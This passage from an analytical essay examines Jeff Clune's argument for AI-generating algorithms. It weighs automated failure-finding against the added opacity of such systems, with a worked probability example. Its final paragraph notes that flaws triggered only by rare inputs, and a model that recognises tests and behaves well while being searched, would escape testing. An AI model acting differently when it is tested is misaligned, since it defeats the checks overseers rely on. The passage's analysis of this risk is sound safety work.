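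Clune no longer uses the argument about inscrutability. The essay doesn't mention black boxes, interpretability or the difficulty of understanding large networks, although it cites the 2019 paper for its warning about the special risks of open-ended algorithms. This doesn't show that he has changed his mind, because he never offered the argument as a reason to build AI-GAs and the essay answers a different question. But his public case now relies on finding failures, which people can sometimes do without understanding the network.

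Such searches could make extra opacity matter less even when interpretability tools work fairly well. Suppose that automated testing finds 60 percent of dangerous flaws on either path, and that interpretability tools find the remaining flaws at their usual rates. In the first row of the original table, the overall chance of finding the flaw becomes 80 percent on the manual path and 71 percent on the AI-GA path. The extra opacity then lowers the chance of finding the flaw by 9 points instead of 23.

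This assumes that tests and tools miss different flaws. A flaw that appears only in response to a rare trigger is hard to find with either, and a model that recognises tests can behave well throughout a very long search. Testing may do almost nothing to reveal flaws like these, so developers would again depend on how much of the network they can understand.
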